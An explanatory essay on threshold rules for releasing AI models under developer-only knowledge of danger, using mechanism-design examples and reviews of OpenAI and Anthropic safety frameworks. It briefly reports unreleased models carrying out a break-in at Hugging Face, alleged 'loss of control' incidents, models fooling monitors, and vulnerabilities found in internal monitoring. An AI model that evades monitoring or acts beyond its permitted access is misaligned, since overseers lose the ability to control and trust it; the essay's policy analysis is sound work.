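# Threshold rules for releasing AI models when only the developer knows how dangerous they are

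## What a release threshold is and what only the developer knows

A release threshold is a level of danger above which an AI developer must not release a new model and below which it may. The rule is hard to apply because the company that built the model is usually best placed to judge how dangerous it is, and that company earns money by releasing it. Economists worked out much of the theory of such situations decades ago while studying insurance, used cars and factory smoke, and a good deal of it applies to AI releases.

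A trained AI model is a large file of numbers (the weights) that determine how the model responds to its input. Once a company has trained and tested a model, it must choose between releasing it to everybody, opening it to some users only, and keeping it in-house. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced this choice in November 2026 and paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the company did so because its safeguards were not yet strong enough to prevent misuse. A week before the announcement, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources to describe arguments inside Anthropic and its rival OpenAI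 over whether to reserve future frontier models (the most capable of their day) for internal use, and even over whether to train new ones at all. No reader of that article, including a regulator, can work out from it how dangerous the models are.

### Forms of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six degrees of release: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, access through the cloud or an API (which lets other people's software send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. Anyone can get the weights of a downloadable model, but the developer may withhold the training data or the code, whereas a fully open model comes with everything, as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) explains.

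For a threshold rule, the most important difference between forms of release is whether the developer can reverse the decision afterwards. It can with hosted or API access, because the model runs on computers that the developer controls, and users only send requests and receive answers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits the researcher Toby Shevlane with naming this arrangement "structured access", under which the developer can enforce its terms of use, monitor what people do and revoke their access. The developer can also begin with a few selected users and add more later, which is called staged release. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives three reasons to start small: the developer has more time to look for flaws, it can update or shut down every running copy with little disruption, and a flaw that it missed does less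 damage when fewer people use the model.

Publishing the weights is different because the developer cannot recall them once people have downloaded them. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress how little protection remains. Anyone with the weights can cheaply remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new data. Licence terms also offer little protection. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes a compromise called gated access, in which only identified people may download parts of a model, but this does not prevent them from passing copies on to others.

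Even hosted access is only partly reversible. Shutting down the server stops further use, but it does not remove malware people have already written with the model's help or rival models they have trained on its answers.

A company that withholds a model from the public may still use it internally, and a release threshold does not address harm from that use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* counts internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment. Companies often run such models with fewer restrictions than customers would face, as Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, and may let them write experimental code or launch training runs. Unreleased models carried out the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal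 doesn't make it safe."

### What the developer knows

Outsiders do not even have a list of which models exist. Once a product is on the market, users complain about it, researchers probe it, and journalists and competitors write about it. Models used only inside a company get none of this scrutiny, so regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal systems a company has, what the systems can do or what the company uses them for. This is Kwon and Casper's central complaint, and it seems right. Two 2025 laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. But neither law requires developers to hand over the test data behind the summaries or gives the state a way to verify them independently.

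Developers also have the test results, most importantly those from tests without safeguards. They keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request, and can measure how much these versions would help someone planning a cyberattack. An outsider who tests the commercial product meets refusals and filters, and cannot tell whether the model is unable to help or is just refusing. The difference affects how dangerous the model is, because safeguards fail. Some outside evaluators get access before release, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that they often have limited access, limited technical information and little time. For example, Apollo Research, an evaluation company, and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

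The developer also knows which of its protections failed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists information that companies should disclose and arguably mostly don't. The list includes whether testers could get a model to fool its monitors consistently, how long models run without human steering, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The answers can be informative. David Rein of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic had given him access that most outsiders never get.

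Incidents in internal use are also among the things only the developer knows. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested the figure yet. If it is roughly right, outsiders had been judging OpenAI's models while knowing about only a small share of the incidents.

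Even a company's training schedule is private. Anthropic announced in the same month that it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile post on techtrenches.dev, asked how anyone outside the company would know, since Anthropic is the only source for both dates. The question is fair, though the post concedes that something probably moved, because the company's share prospectus had also mentioned a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

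The gap between what the developer knows and what the public knows can change. OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to show four outside evaluators unfinished versions of models, training data and monitoring systems. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reproduces the terms for Apollo Research. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. The public will therefore learn more than before, and will know where some of the missing information is. But the gap could also widen. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected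 public deployment.

### What nobody knows well

Even the developer does not know exactly how dangerous its model is. Tests of dangerous capabilities measure what a model can do, but the harm it will cause also depends on who gets hold of it, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds little guidance on how to estimate that harm from a model's capabilities. The tests may also miss abilities that a model has, because evaluators may give it less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than real users later will. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can shift the results. For rare and very severe harms, there is hardly any history from which to estimate a frequency.

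The developer therefore has an estimate based on better evidence than anyone else has, and the accuracy of such estimates is an empirical question. A clever rule may induce a company to reveal what it knows and may give it reasons to investigate further, but no rule can induce it to reveal what it has never found out.

The theory also simplifies by treating the developer as one decision-maker. Employees told Mills that they feared executives would put profit before safety, which suggests that different people in the same firm have the knowledge and the authority. The simplification is probably good enough for the release decision itself.

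### Two cutoffs

A small example shows the conflict precisely. It uses round, illustrative numbers to keep the arithmetic easy, and nobody has measured these quantities for any real model.

The danger level of a model, θ (theta), measures the expected harm from releasing it on a scale from 0 to 1. Before anybody has tested the model, θ is equally likely to lie anywhere on that scale. Release causes expected harm of 100θ, where "expected" means an average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability. For example, a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss of 3,000, and otherwise no loss, has an expected harm of 30, so θ = 0.30. The developer can still be unsure how much harm release would cause, since θ can be the best estimate that its evidence supports. Only the developer learns θ, from its tests.

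Release also brings society a benefit of 30, of which 20 is the developer's profit and 10 goes to users and others. The developer bears a share χ (chi) = 0.25 of the harm, through liability, lost reputation or its own concern for the people affected. If the developer withholds the model, everybody gets zero. This simplification ignores the profits and dangers of internal use.

Society as a whole gains from release if the benefit exceeds the harm:

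30 − 100θ > 0, so θ < 30/100 = 0.30.

This is the social cutoff. The developer makes the same comparison with its own figures, a profit of 20 against a quarter of the harm:

20 − 0.25 × 100θ > 0, so θ < 20/25 = 0.80.

This is the developer's own cutoff. At five danger levels the two sums come out as follows.

| Danger level θ | Net gain to society from release | Net gain to the developer from release |
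|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 10 | 15 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 0.50 | −20 | 7.5 |
| 0.80 | −50 | 0 |
| 0.90 | −60 | −2.5 |

Releasing a model below 0.30 benefits both the developer and society as a whole. Above 0.80, release would hurt both, and the developer withholds the model without any rule because even a quarter of the harm outweighs its profit. The problem is the models between 0.30 and 0.80, which the developer gains by releasing at a loss to society. In this example, they make up half of all models.

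### The vocabulary of the problem

Of the 50 units of harm from a model in the middle of that range (θ = 0.50), 37.5 fall on people who have no say in the decision. Economists call this an *externality*, an effect of someone's action that falls on others and that the actor therefore leaves out of account. The 10 units of benefit to users are also an externality, but a positive one. The developer's *private information* is its knowledge of θ, which others can neither observe nor check. The difficulty comes from the combination of externalities and private information. If regulators could see θ, they could forbid the release. If the developer bore all the harm and received all the benefit, it would choose as society would, so its private information would do no damage.

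Leaving the decision to the developer, with no payment, test or penalty attached, is called *discretion*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". In the example, a developer with discretion is not willing to hold back a model at 0.50.

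*Commitment* means binding oneself in advance to a rule that one may later wish to break. A developer may sincerely promise in January to withhold any model above 0.30. It might make this promise in a safety framework, which is a published policy stating which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards or halts. In June it has a model at 0.50 and would lose 7.5 by keeping the promise. The promise is a commitment only if something makes breaking it impossible or too expensive, such as a contract, a fine, or a regulator that can block the release.

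An *equilibrium* is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behavior, and people's beliefs match what the others actually do. Suppose regulators approved every model whose developer merely claimed a danger level of 0.20. The developers at 0.50 and 0.70 would then claim 0.20 too. The regulators would be wrong to believe them, so trusting bare claims is not an equilibrium. Economists call it *pooling* when developers with different danger levels all act alike, as in this example, and *separating* when they act differently, so that an observer can tell them apart.

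Any developer can say its model is safe, so words alone don't separate safe developers from unsafe ones. In *signalling*, the informed party moves first and does something costly from which others can infer what it knows. A developer might, for instance, deposit a large sum that it forfeits if its model causes serious damage. The expected loss is small if the model is safe and large if it is not. In *screening*, the uninformed party sets the terms and learns from which ones developers choose. A regulator could offer quick approval to companies that open their internal records to inspectors and slow approval to those that refuse.

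*Disclosure* means showing evidence that others can verify, such as the complete logs of a test, rather than asserting that the test went well. The developer can choose what to show but cannot pass off a bad result as a good one if the evidence is verifiable.

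## When a cutoff is the right rule, and why it cannot simply be imposed

In the example, every model brings society the same benefit, while the harm grows with the danger level θ. One cutoff, at 0.30, is enough because the net gain from release changes sign only once, from positive to negative. One cutoff would still be enough if the net gain rose over some range of θ, as long as it never went back above zero after falling below it.

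Economists call this the single-crossing condition. As *Testing Single Crossing Property with Stochastic Choice Data* (2025) states it, anyone who prefers the higher of two actions in one state of the world must also prefer it in every higher state. Here the states are danger levels and the "higher" action is withholding, so if society should withhold a model at 0.40, it should also withhold one at 0.50 or 0.90. *Comparative risk attitude and the aggregation of single-crossing* (2025) defines the condition formally. A function φ is single-crossing if, for every θ′ above θ, φ(θ) ≥ 0 implies φ(θ′) ≥ 0 and φ(θ) > 0 implies φ(θ′) > 0. Society's gain from withholding, 100θ − 30, meets this definition.

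### Dual use

The assumption that the benefit is constant is doubtful for AI. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them, so the same capability that raises the harm may also raise the benefit.

This need not ruin the rule. Suppose the benefit is 60θ and the harm is 100θ², so that θ still ranks models by danger although harm is no longer proportional to it. The net gain is

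60θ − 100θ² = θ(60 − 100θ),

which is positive below 0.60 and negative above. The cutoff survives, at 0.60, but the best model to release is now one at 0.30, with a net gain of 9, and a perfectly harmless model is worth nothing. Measuring danger by expected harm instead would change only the number: harm at the cutoff is 36, so the cutoff would be 0.36.

The condition fails if every release also does a fixed harm of 5. The net gain is then positive only between 0.10 and 0.50, so the right rule needs a floor as well as a ceiling. However, a regulator who ignored the floor would lose only about 0.2 on average.

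A worse case arises if defensive uses appear only at high θ. Suppose harm is again 100θ and the benefit is 30, except that models at 0.70 and above can repair software flaws on a large scale without human help, which raises their benefit to 90. Release is now right below 0.30 and between 0.70 and 0.90, and wrong elsewhere. A regulator restricted to one cutoff can set it at 0.30 and forgo the strong defensive models, or at 0.90 and let through all the bad ones between 0.30 and 0.70. The average values are 4.5 and −1.5, against 6.5 for a rule that allows release only in the two right ranges. Nobody has the data to tell whether real capabilities jump like this.

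Even when a cutoff is right for each use of a general-purpose model, it can be wrong for all uses combined. Take three models with danger levels of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80. Suppose their net gains are 2, −12 and −3 in cybersecurity, and 6 each in medicine. Cybersecurity alone calls for a cutoff between 0.20 and 0.50, and medicine alone calls for releasing all three. The totals are 8, −6 and 3, so society should release the safest and the most dangerous model and withhold the one in the middle. *Comparative risk attitude and the aggregation of single-crossing* examines when sums keep the single-crossing property. The condition is that the gain in one use, divided by the loss in the other, must never rise with danger. Here that ratio rises from 6/12 to 6/3 between the second and third models.

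The case for a cutoff depends on a claim about how benefit and harm vary together, and anyone who proposes a threshold should defend that claim. The claim holds in the original example, but even there a regulator cannot enforce the cutoff just by announcing it.

### Why asking the developer does not work

Suppose the regulator can block any release and can commit to a rule in advance. It doesn't know θ, has no tests, cannot charge or pay the developer, and cannot punish anyone afterwards. It can only ask the developer how dangerous the model is and act on the answer.

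Approving every model whose developer reports a danger level below 0.30 does not enforce that cutoff, because developers also profit from releasing models between 0.30 and 0.80. Every developer with a model below 0.80 therefore reports a level below 0.30.

A more complicated procedure, with several rounds of questions or some element of chance, would not help the regulator enforce the cutoff. The proof uses the revelation principle (Gibbard 1973; Myerson 1979), a result from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people with private information. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), which treats the regulator as the designer and AI companies as the informed parties, restates the principle. A simple procedure, in which the developer only reports θ and has no reason to lie, can achieve anything a complicated one can. So if no simple procedure of this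 kind can enforce the cutoff, no procedure can.

Let p(r) be the probability that the regulator approves a model after the report r. A developer whose true danger level is θ then expects to gain

p(r) × (20 − 25θ).

The term in brackets is 15 for a developer at 0.20 and 7.5 for one at 0.50. Both figures are positive, so both developers want the highest probability of approval they can get. The developer at 0.50 reports honestly only if p(0.50) is at least as high as p(0.20), and the developer at 0.20 does so only if the reverse is true, so the two probabilities must be equal. The same argument applies to any two developers below 0.80, so they all face one probability of approval, p. A cutoff at 0.30 is therefore impossible, because it needs a probability of 1 just below 0.30 and 0 just above.

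Developers above 0.80 lose from release and choose whatever report gives them the lowest probability on offer, q. Every procedure thus comes down to two numbers, and its average value to society is

−8p − 12q,

where −8 is the contribution of all models below 0.80 and −12 that of all models above. With p = q = 0 the regulator bans everything. With p = 1 and q = 0 it leaves the decision to the developer, which is discretion. With p = q = 1 every model goes out, including those that the developer would rather keep.

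A lottery over these options can't do better than the best of them, because its result is a weighted average of theirs. For example, if the regulator approves half of all applications at random and lets developers above 0.80 withhold, the result is −4, halfway between a ban and discretion.

The proof assumes that the regulator can only ask the developer how dangerous the model is, which leaves out several things that could lead to an honest report. A company whose managers refuse to lie would report honestly, though the regulator would have to know which companies those are. Tests and fees can make a false report risky or expensive, and the law can make the developer bear a larger share of the harm.

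### What the options are worth

The average value of a cutoff c, if the developer applies it to itself, takes one line to derive. The developer releases a share c of all models, and their average danger level is c/2, so each brings an average net gain of 30 − 50c. Multiplying by the share released gives

30c − 50c².

The developer's own cutoff is 0.20/χ, where χ is the share of harm that it bears.

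| Rule | Cutoff c | Share of harm χ at which the developer would choose it | Average value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | none | 0 |
| Social cutoff | 0.30 | 2/3 | 4.5 |
| A more lenient cutoff | 0.50 | 2/5 | 2.5 |
| Break-even with a ban | 0.60 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Discretion in the example | 0.80 | 1/4 | −8 |
| Release of everything | 1 | 1/5 or less | −20 |

Discretion beats a ban only if c is below 0.60, that is, if the developer bears more than a third of the harm. The developer in the example bears a quarter, so the regulator should ban all releases even though 30% of models are worth releasing. Developers of safe models bear part of the loss. A company with a model at 0.10 would gain 17.5 from releasing it but cannot, because the regulator has no more reason to believe that company than one with a model at 0.70.

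The one-third figure is specific to this example and should not be applied to real companies. It depends, among other things, on how common dangerous models are. If danger levels were instead spread evenly between 0 and 0.50, the same developer, with the same χ of 0.25, would release everything. The average danger would be 0.25, and discretion would be worth 5, clearly better than a ban. People who disagree about whether to trust AI companies with release decisions may agree on all the economics and differ only on how many models are dangerous.

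### Delegation and cheap talk

The regulator's dilemma is a simple case of a problem that Bengt Holmström posed around 1980 in *On The Theory of Delegation*. A principal, such as a regulator, depends on an agent who knows more but has different goals, and the principal cannot make payments that depend on what the agent does. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, showed that the principal's problem reduces to choosing a set of permitted decisions, from which the agent picks its favourite. Here the only possible decisions are "release" and "withhold", so the regulator has just three sets to choose from. Permitting only "withhold" is a ban, permitting only "release" means every model is released, and permitting both gives the developer discretion.

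When the decision can take many values, such as a price or a number of users, the principal can do better by setting limits. Alonso and Matouschek found that it is best to permit an interval of decisions if the two sides' preferences are close enough. Under one of their conditions, restated in *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022), the best set of permitted decisions contains no decision, one decision or an interval. In an earlier article, *Relational delegation* (2007), Alonso and Matouschek examined principals who can only partly commit to a rule, and found that when preferences differ only slightly, it is best to let the agent make any decision below a threshold.

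The threshold in this literature differs from a release threshold because it limits what the agent does, which the principal can see. A regulator could in principle enforce a cap of 10,000 users, or a rule that the weights must stay on the company's servers. It cannot enforce a cap on danger in the same way, because it doesn't see θ.

Intermediate options can also make lotteries useful again. Hu and Lei (2022), in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, give an example about a political adviser that can be adapted to AI releases. In the AI version, a developer values wide release at 2, limited release at 1 and no release at 0, whatever the danger. Half of all models are suited to limited release and half to wide release. The regulator gains 1 if the form of release suits the model, loses 3 if it doesn't, and gets 0 if the model is withheld. Without information it would withhold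 every model, since either form of release is worth −1 on average. It could instead approve every request for limited release and approve each request for wide release with probability one half, withholding the model otherwise. The developer then expects 1 from either request, so it has no reason to lie. If the developer requests the form that suits each model, the regulator earns 1 on half the models and an average of 0.5 on the other half, or 0.75 overall.

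This is clever, but hard to imagine in practice. The developer is honest only because it is exactly indifferent, and the regulator must refuse half of the wide releases it now believes to be suitable, which would be awkward to explain to a court. Theoretical results on lotteries are also mixed. *Stochastic Mechanisms in Settings without Monetary Transfers* (Kovac and Mylovanov, 2006) constructs a case in which lotteries get arbitrarily close to what a fully informed principal would achieve, but it also shows that under common assumptions a rule without chance is best. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) derives an optimal rule that picks the set of permitted actions at random. When the only actions are release and withholding, such a rule can only choose at random among the three options above.

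So far the regulator could commit to its rule. If it cannot, the developer's report is what economists call cheap talk, a message that costs nothing and that nobody can check, and the regulator simply does what looks best after hearing it. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare cover the extremes: parties with identical interests can tell each other everything, while with directly opposed interests talk is no better than babbling. For the cases in between, Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the informed party reveals only a range in which its information lies, and that communication is more informative when the two sides want more similar things. (Kono and Kandori (2021) later found mistakes in one of the proofs and repaired it; the theorem itself stands.)

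In the example, a developer whose danger level is above 0.80 readily admits it, since it doesn't want to release the model anyway. The others reveal only that they are below 0.80. Their average danger level is 0.40, so the expected harm is 40 against a benefit of 30, and the regulator refuses. If the developer's own cutoff were 0.50, the average would be 0.25 and the regulator would approve. The dividing line between refusal and approval is again a share of harm of one third, so this regulator gains nothing from being able to commit.

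Companies might also prefer not to be asked how dangerous their models are. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, found that when the two parties disagree enough, communication helps the decision-maker and hurts the informed party, whether or not the decision-maker commits to a rule in advance. They suggest this as a possible reason for legal limits on what information regulators may demand. Communication doesn't hurt the developer in the yes-or-no example, because a developer facing a ban has nothing to lose by talking, but it could when regulators choose among several forms of release.

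### Substitutes

The argument so far assumes that withholding a model prevents its harm, but people who want to misuse it may be able to get something similar elsewhere. Commey (2026) models this objection in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. Restriction delays only those who have no substitute, and they may not be the people it is meant to stop. A state agency can steal weights, copy a hosted model by training on its answers, or use a foreign release, while a volunteer who maintains open-source software often can't do any of these.

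Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute after a random delay, with a constant chance per unit of time: λS for adversaries and λD for defenders. The illustrative baseline rates are 0.95 and 0.70 a year, or average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The main result is that restriction gives adversaries more time with access than defenders, on average and with later years counting for less, exactly when λS > λD. At the baseline discount rate of 0.35 a year, adversaries get about 2.09 years and defenders 1.90. Defenders would still find a substitute first in about 42% of cases.

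If the model is equally useful to everyone, the amount an immediate release helps someone at a given date is proportional to the chance that they would otherwise still lack a substitute. After one year at the baseline rates, that chance is about 39% for adversaries and 50% for defenders, so release helps defenders more. Other rates can easily reverse this result. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release helps adversaries 3.7 times as much as defenders. Either way, amateurs who would never find a substitute get almost the full benefit of a release.

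Commey also derives a threshold at which the better policy switches from controlled access to broad release. In a simplified version with linear damage, broad release is better if adversaries find substitutes faster than

λS* = ρk/(1 − k),

where ρ is the discount rate. The number k is the net loss from release if adversaries could never find a substitute, as a fraction of the harm they would do with permanent access. (Commey writes θ for k, which has nothing to do with the danger level here.) For example, with ρ = 0.35 and k = 0.5 the threshold is 0.35, so broad release wins if adversaries would need less than about 2.9 years on average. With k = 0.8 they would have to need less than about eight and a half months. If k is not between 0 and 1, there is no threshold. Severe misuse by amateurs can make control better however fast adversaries are, and large benefits can make release better however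 slow they are.

The full model compares four policies. At the baseline, the best policy is to give selected defenders the AI model first and publish the weights with safeguards 1.72 years later. Releasing the weights immediately with safeguards is nearly as good, controlled access is clearly worse, and releasing the weights with minimal restrictions is worst. Commey notes that the 1.72-year window is not a recommendation, because it is close to the full model's two-year maximum.

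The baseline values are assumptions, so Commey also ran the comparison for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of the quarter of combinations with the least misuse by amateurs and 38.2% of the quarter with the most.

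Commey warns against reading these shares as the odds that a policy is right. They depend heavily on the ranges the analyst picks. In two further scans of 2,048 points each, controlled access won 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones, where it almost tied with safeguarded release at 33.4%. Assumptions about benefits and about the risks of the controlled system affected the ranking at least as much as the speed of substitution did. The model also excludes events that give everyone access at once, which a major foreign release could do.

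Nobody has measured the two central rates. Commey cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models match the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months previously. But the lag between release dates does not measure how long a particular group needs to obtain and use a substitute. When responding to the break-in at Hugging Face, the company's team first tried commercial hosted models, which refused to analyse the real attack material, and then finished the job with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines. Restrictions slowed down this defender, but one incident without a comparison case cannot show how often this happens.

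Commey calls a capability threshold "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule", because two equally capable models can need different release policies. This objection seems right for thresholds on capability, but it is weaker against a threshold on θ, provided that θ counts only the harm that release adds. A model that gives adversaries only what they already have would then have a low θ. Differences in benefit are harder to handle. If one model brings society a benefit of 30 and another, more useful to defenders, brings a benefit of 50, the right cutoffs are 0.30 and 0.50, so no single published cutoff suits both.

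Substitutes also affect who is better informed. The developer knows best what its model can do, but an intelligence agency may know more about stolen weights and foreign laboratories, and software maintainers know how quickly they can turn access into working repairs. The regulator may be better informed than the developer on these points, and the developer's estimate of θ may be wrong because it lacks this information.

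## Thresholds that developers set and apply themselves

A regulator who can only ask questions cannot enforce a cutoff, but the developer knows θ and could apply one to its own models. Many companies have promised something like this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve that published safety frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. These frameworks base their thresholds on what a model can do rather than on θ.

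### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High level if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

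To place a model on this scale, OpenAI first runs automated tests. It sets in advance the scores that indicate a model may have reached a level. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then weighs the results with any other evidence and can ask for deeper studies by experts. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For a Critical model, OpenAI needs such safeguards during development too, and must halt development until it has specified what they are. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May 2026 for its legal duties in California and the EU, but still called the *Preparedness Framework* its foundation.

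The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* relies less on fixed tests and more on written argument. Anthropic's staff assess the risk from its models and publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in 2024, also ties safeguards to thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
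|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | High and Critical in three areas | Help with known chemical or biological weapons; help with novel ones; AI in a position to commit serious sabotage; automated research |
| Evidence | Automated tests, then expert studies if needed | Tests and other evidence, combined in a written risk analysis |
| Response | Safeguards before release (High) and also during development (Critical) | A company plan for each threshold, plus stricter recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone |
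| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice; the board can reverse the decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and a trust must also approve if the case leans on the risk that rivals pose anyway |
| Who changes the rule | The same people, by the same process | The chief executive and that officer propose; the board approves after consulting the trust |

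Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees that helps oversee the company. Anthropic's chief executive needs the board's consent to change the company's threshold rule for releasing models, whereas OpenAI's can change its rule unless the board steps in. At both companies, the person who decides whether to release a model also has a large say in the rule.

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, graded all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best score achieved on each criterion would reach 54%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Most companies used phrases such as "may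 consider" for major steps like pausing development. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification.

The detailed findings are more useful than the percentages. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper by one of the same authors, and scoring involves judgement. The grades measure whether a company has written down a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may also be natural in such a young industry. Their grade for Anthropic predates the company's complete rewrite of its policy in February 2026.

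### When a promise to oneself binds

Take again the developer that promises in advance to withhold any model above 0.30. If it breaks the promise, it suffers a loss B, perhaps because customers leave, employees resign or the state fines it. It keeps the promise only if this loss exceeds its gain from release:

B > 20 − 25θ.

The developer is most tempted to break its promise just above the threshold, where releasing a model would bring it almost 12.5. If B is less than 12.5, the developer breaks its promise for every model between 0.30 and (20 − B)/25.

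| Loss from breaking the promise, B | Cutoff that the developer actually applies | Average value to society, leaving out B itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −8 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 12.5 | 0.30 | 4.5 |

A weak promise is better than none, because it first stops the most dangerous of the models that a developer is tempted to release. But the developer loses B only if somebody notices the breach. If outsiders detect one breach in four, the loss after detection must be 50 to have the same effect as a certain loss of 12.5. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, who add that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Such a fine is small compared with the revenue from a successful frontier model, and it also gives companies a reason to write frameworks that are hard to violate.

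A developer that could bind itself perfectly might still choose the wrong threshold. Before it learns θ, it expects a gain of 8 under discretion and 4.875 under a binding cutoff of 0.30, so it would not adopt that cutoff voluntarily. If the alternative were a ban, it would offer to commit to the most lenient cutoff that the regulator prefers to a ban, which is just below 0.60. The developer would then expect a gain of almost 7.5, and society would gain almost nothing.

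Outsiders may also not know how large B is. Li (2026) examines this problem in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, where a borrower promises an investor an interest rate r and loses her collateral w if she defaults. An investor who is sure of repayment invests r, so the borrower owes r(1 + r), and her promise is credible only if w is at least that much. A borrower with collateral of 0.75 can credibly promise a rate of 0.50 and gains r − r² = 0.25, while one with collateral of 0.24 can promise only 0.20 and gains 0.16.

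If the investor can't see the collateral, the poorer borrower would copy the offer of 0.50, take the larger investment and default. Li proves that both borrowers then end up with 0.16, given a standard restriction on what investors may believe after an unexpected offer. The investor treats every borrower as the least committed one, so only measures that improve the worst case help.

Applied to AI, this would mean that a company whose staff would resign over a broken pledge gets no credit for it unless outsiders can verify that they would. A minimum penalty for all companies would help more. However, Li models a single deal, and earlier work on repeated relationships reached the opposite conclusion. AI companies release models repeatedly, so a record of kept promises may make their pledges somewhat more credible.

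### Ways around a threshold

The developer in this model either keeps its promise or breaks it. Real companies have other ways to release a dangerous AI model, and these may harm the company much less than openly breaking the promise.

Developers that set their own thresholds can also change them. Fortune (2025) reported that until April 2025 OpenAI's policy was not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Under the new framework, it could release models rated High if they had suitable safeguards. This is a smaller change than it sounds, because OpenAI had already taken safeguards into account by rerunning its capability tests with them in place, a method it now calls flawed. But OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category, and it may now lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must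 first judge that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, admit the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

Developers also have discretion over which tests to run, and tests can miss what a model can do. A company that would rather not find a dangerous ability can stop looking early, but tests can also fall short without bad faith. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. Others had not been designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective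 than we would like".

Companies can also redefine the safeguard. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the relevant threats came mainly from many people using an unguarded model, rather than from a few employees stealing one. That is plausible, but the change still made the standard easier to meet. OpenAI's wording leaves such decisions to the company's own judgement from the start. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a mixed review, objects that the sections on safeguards mostly give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

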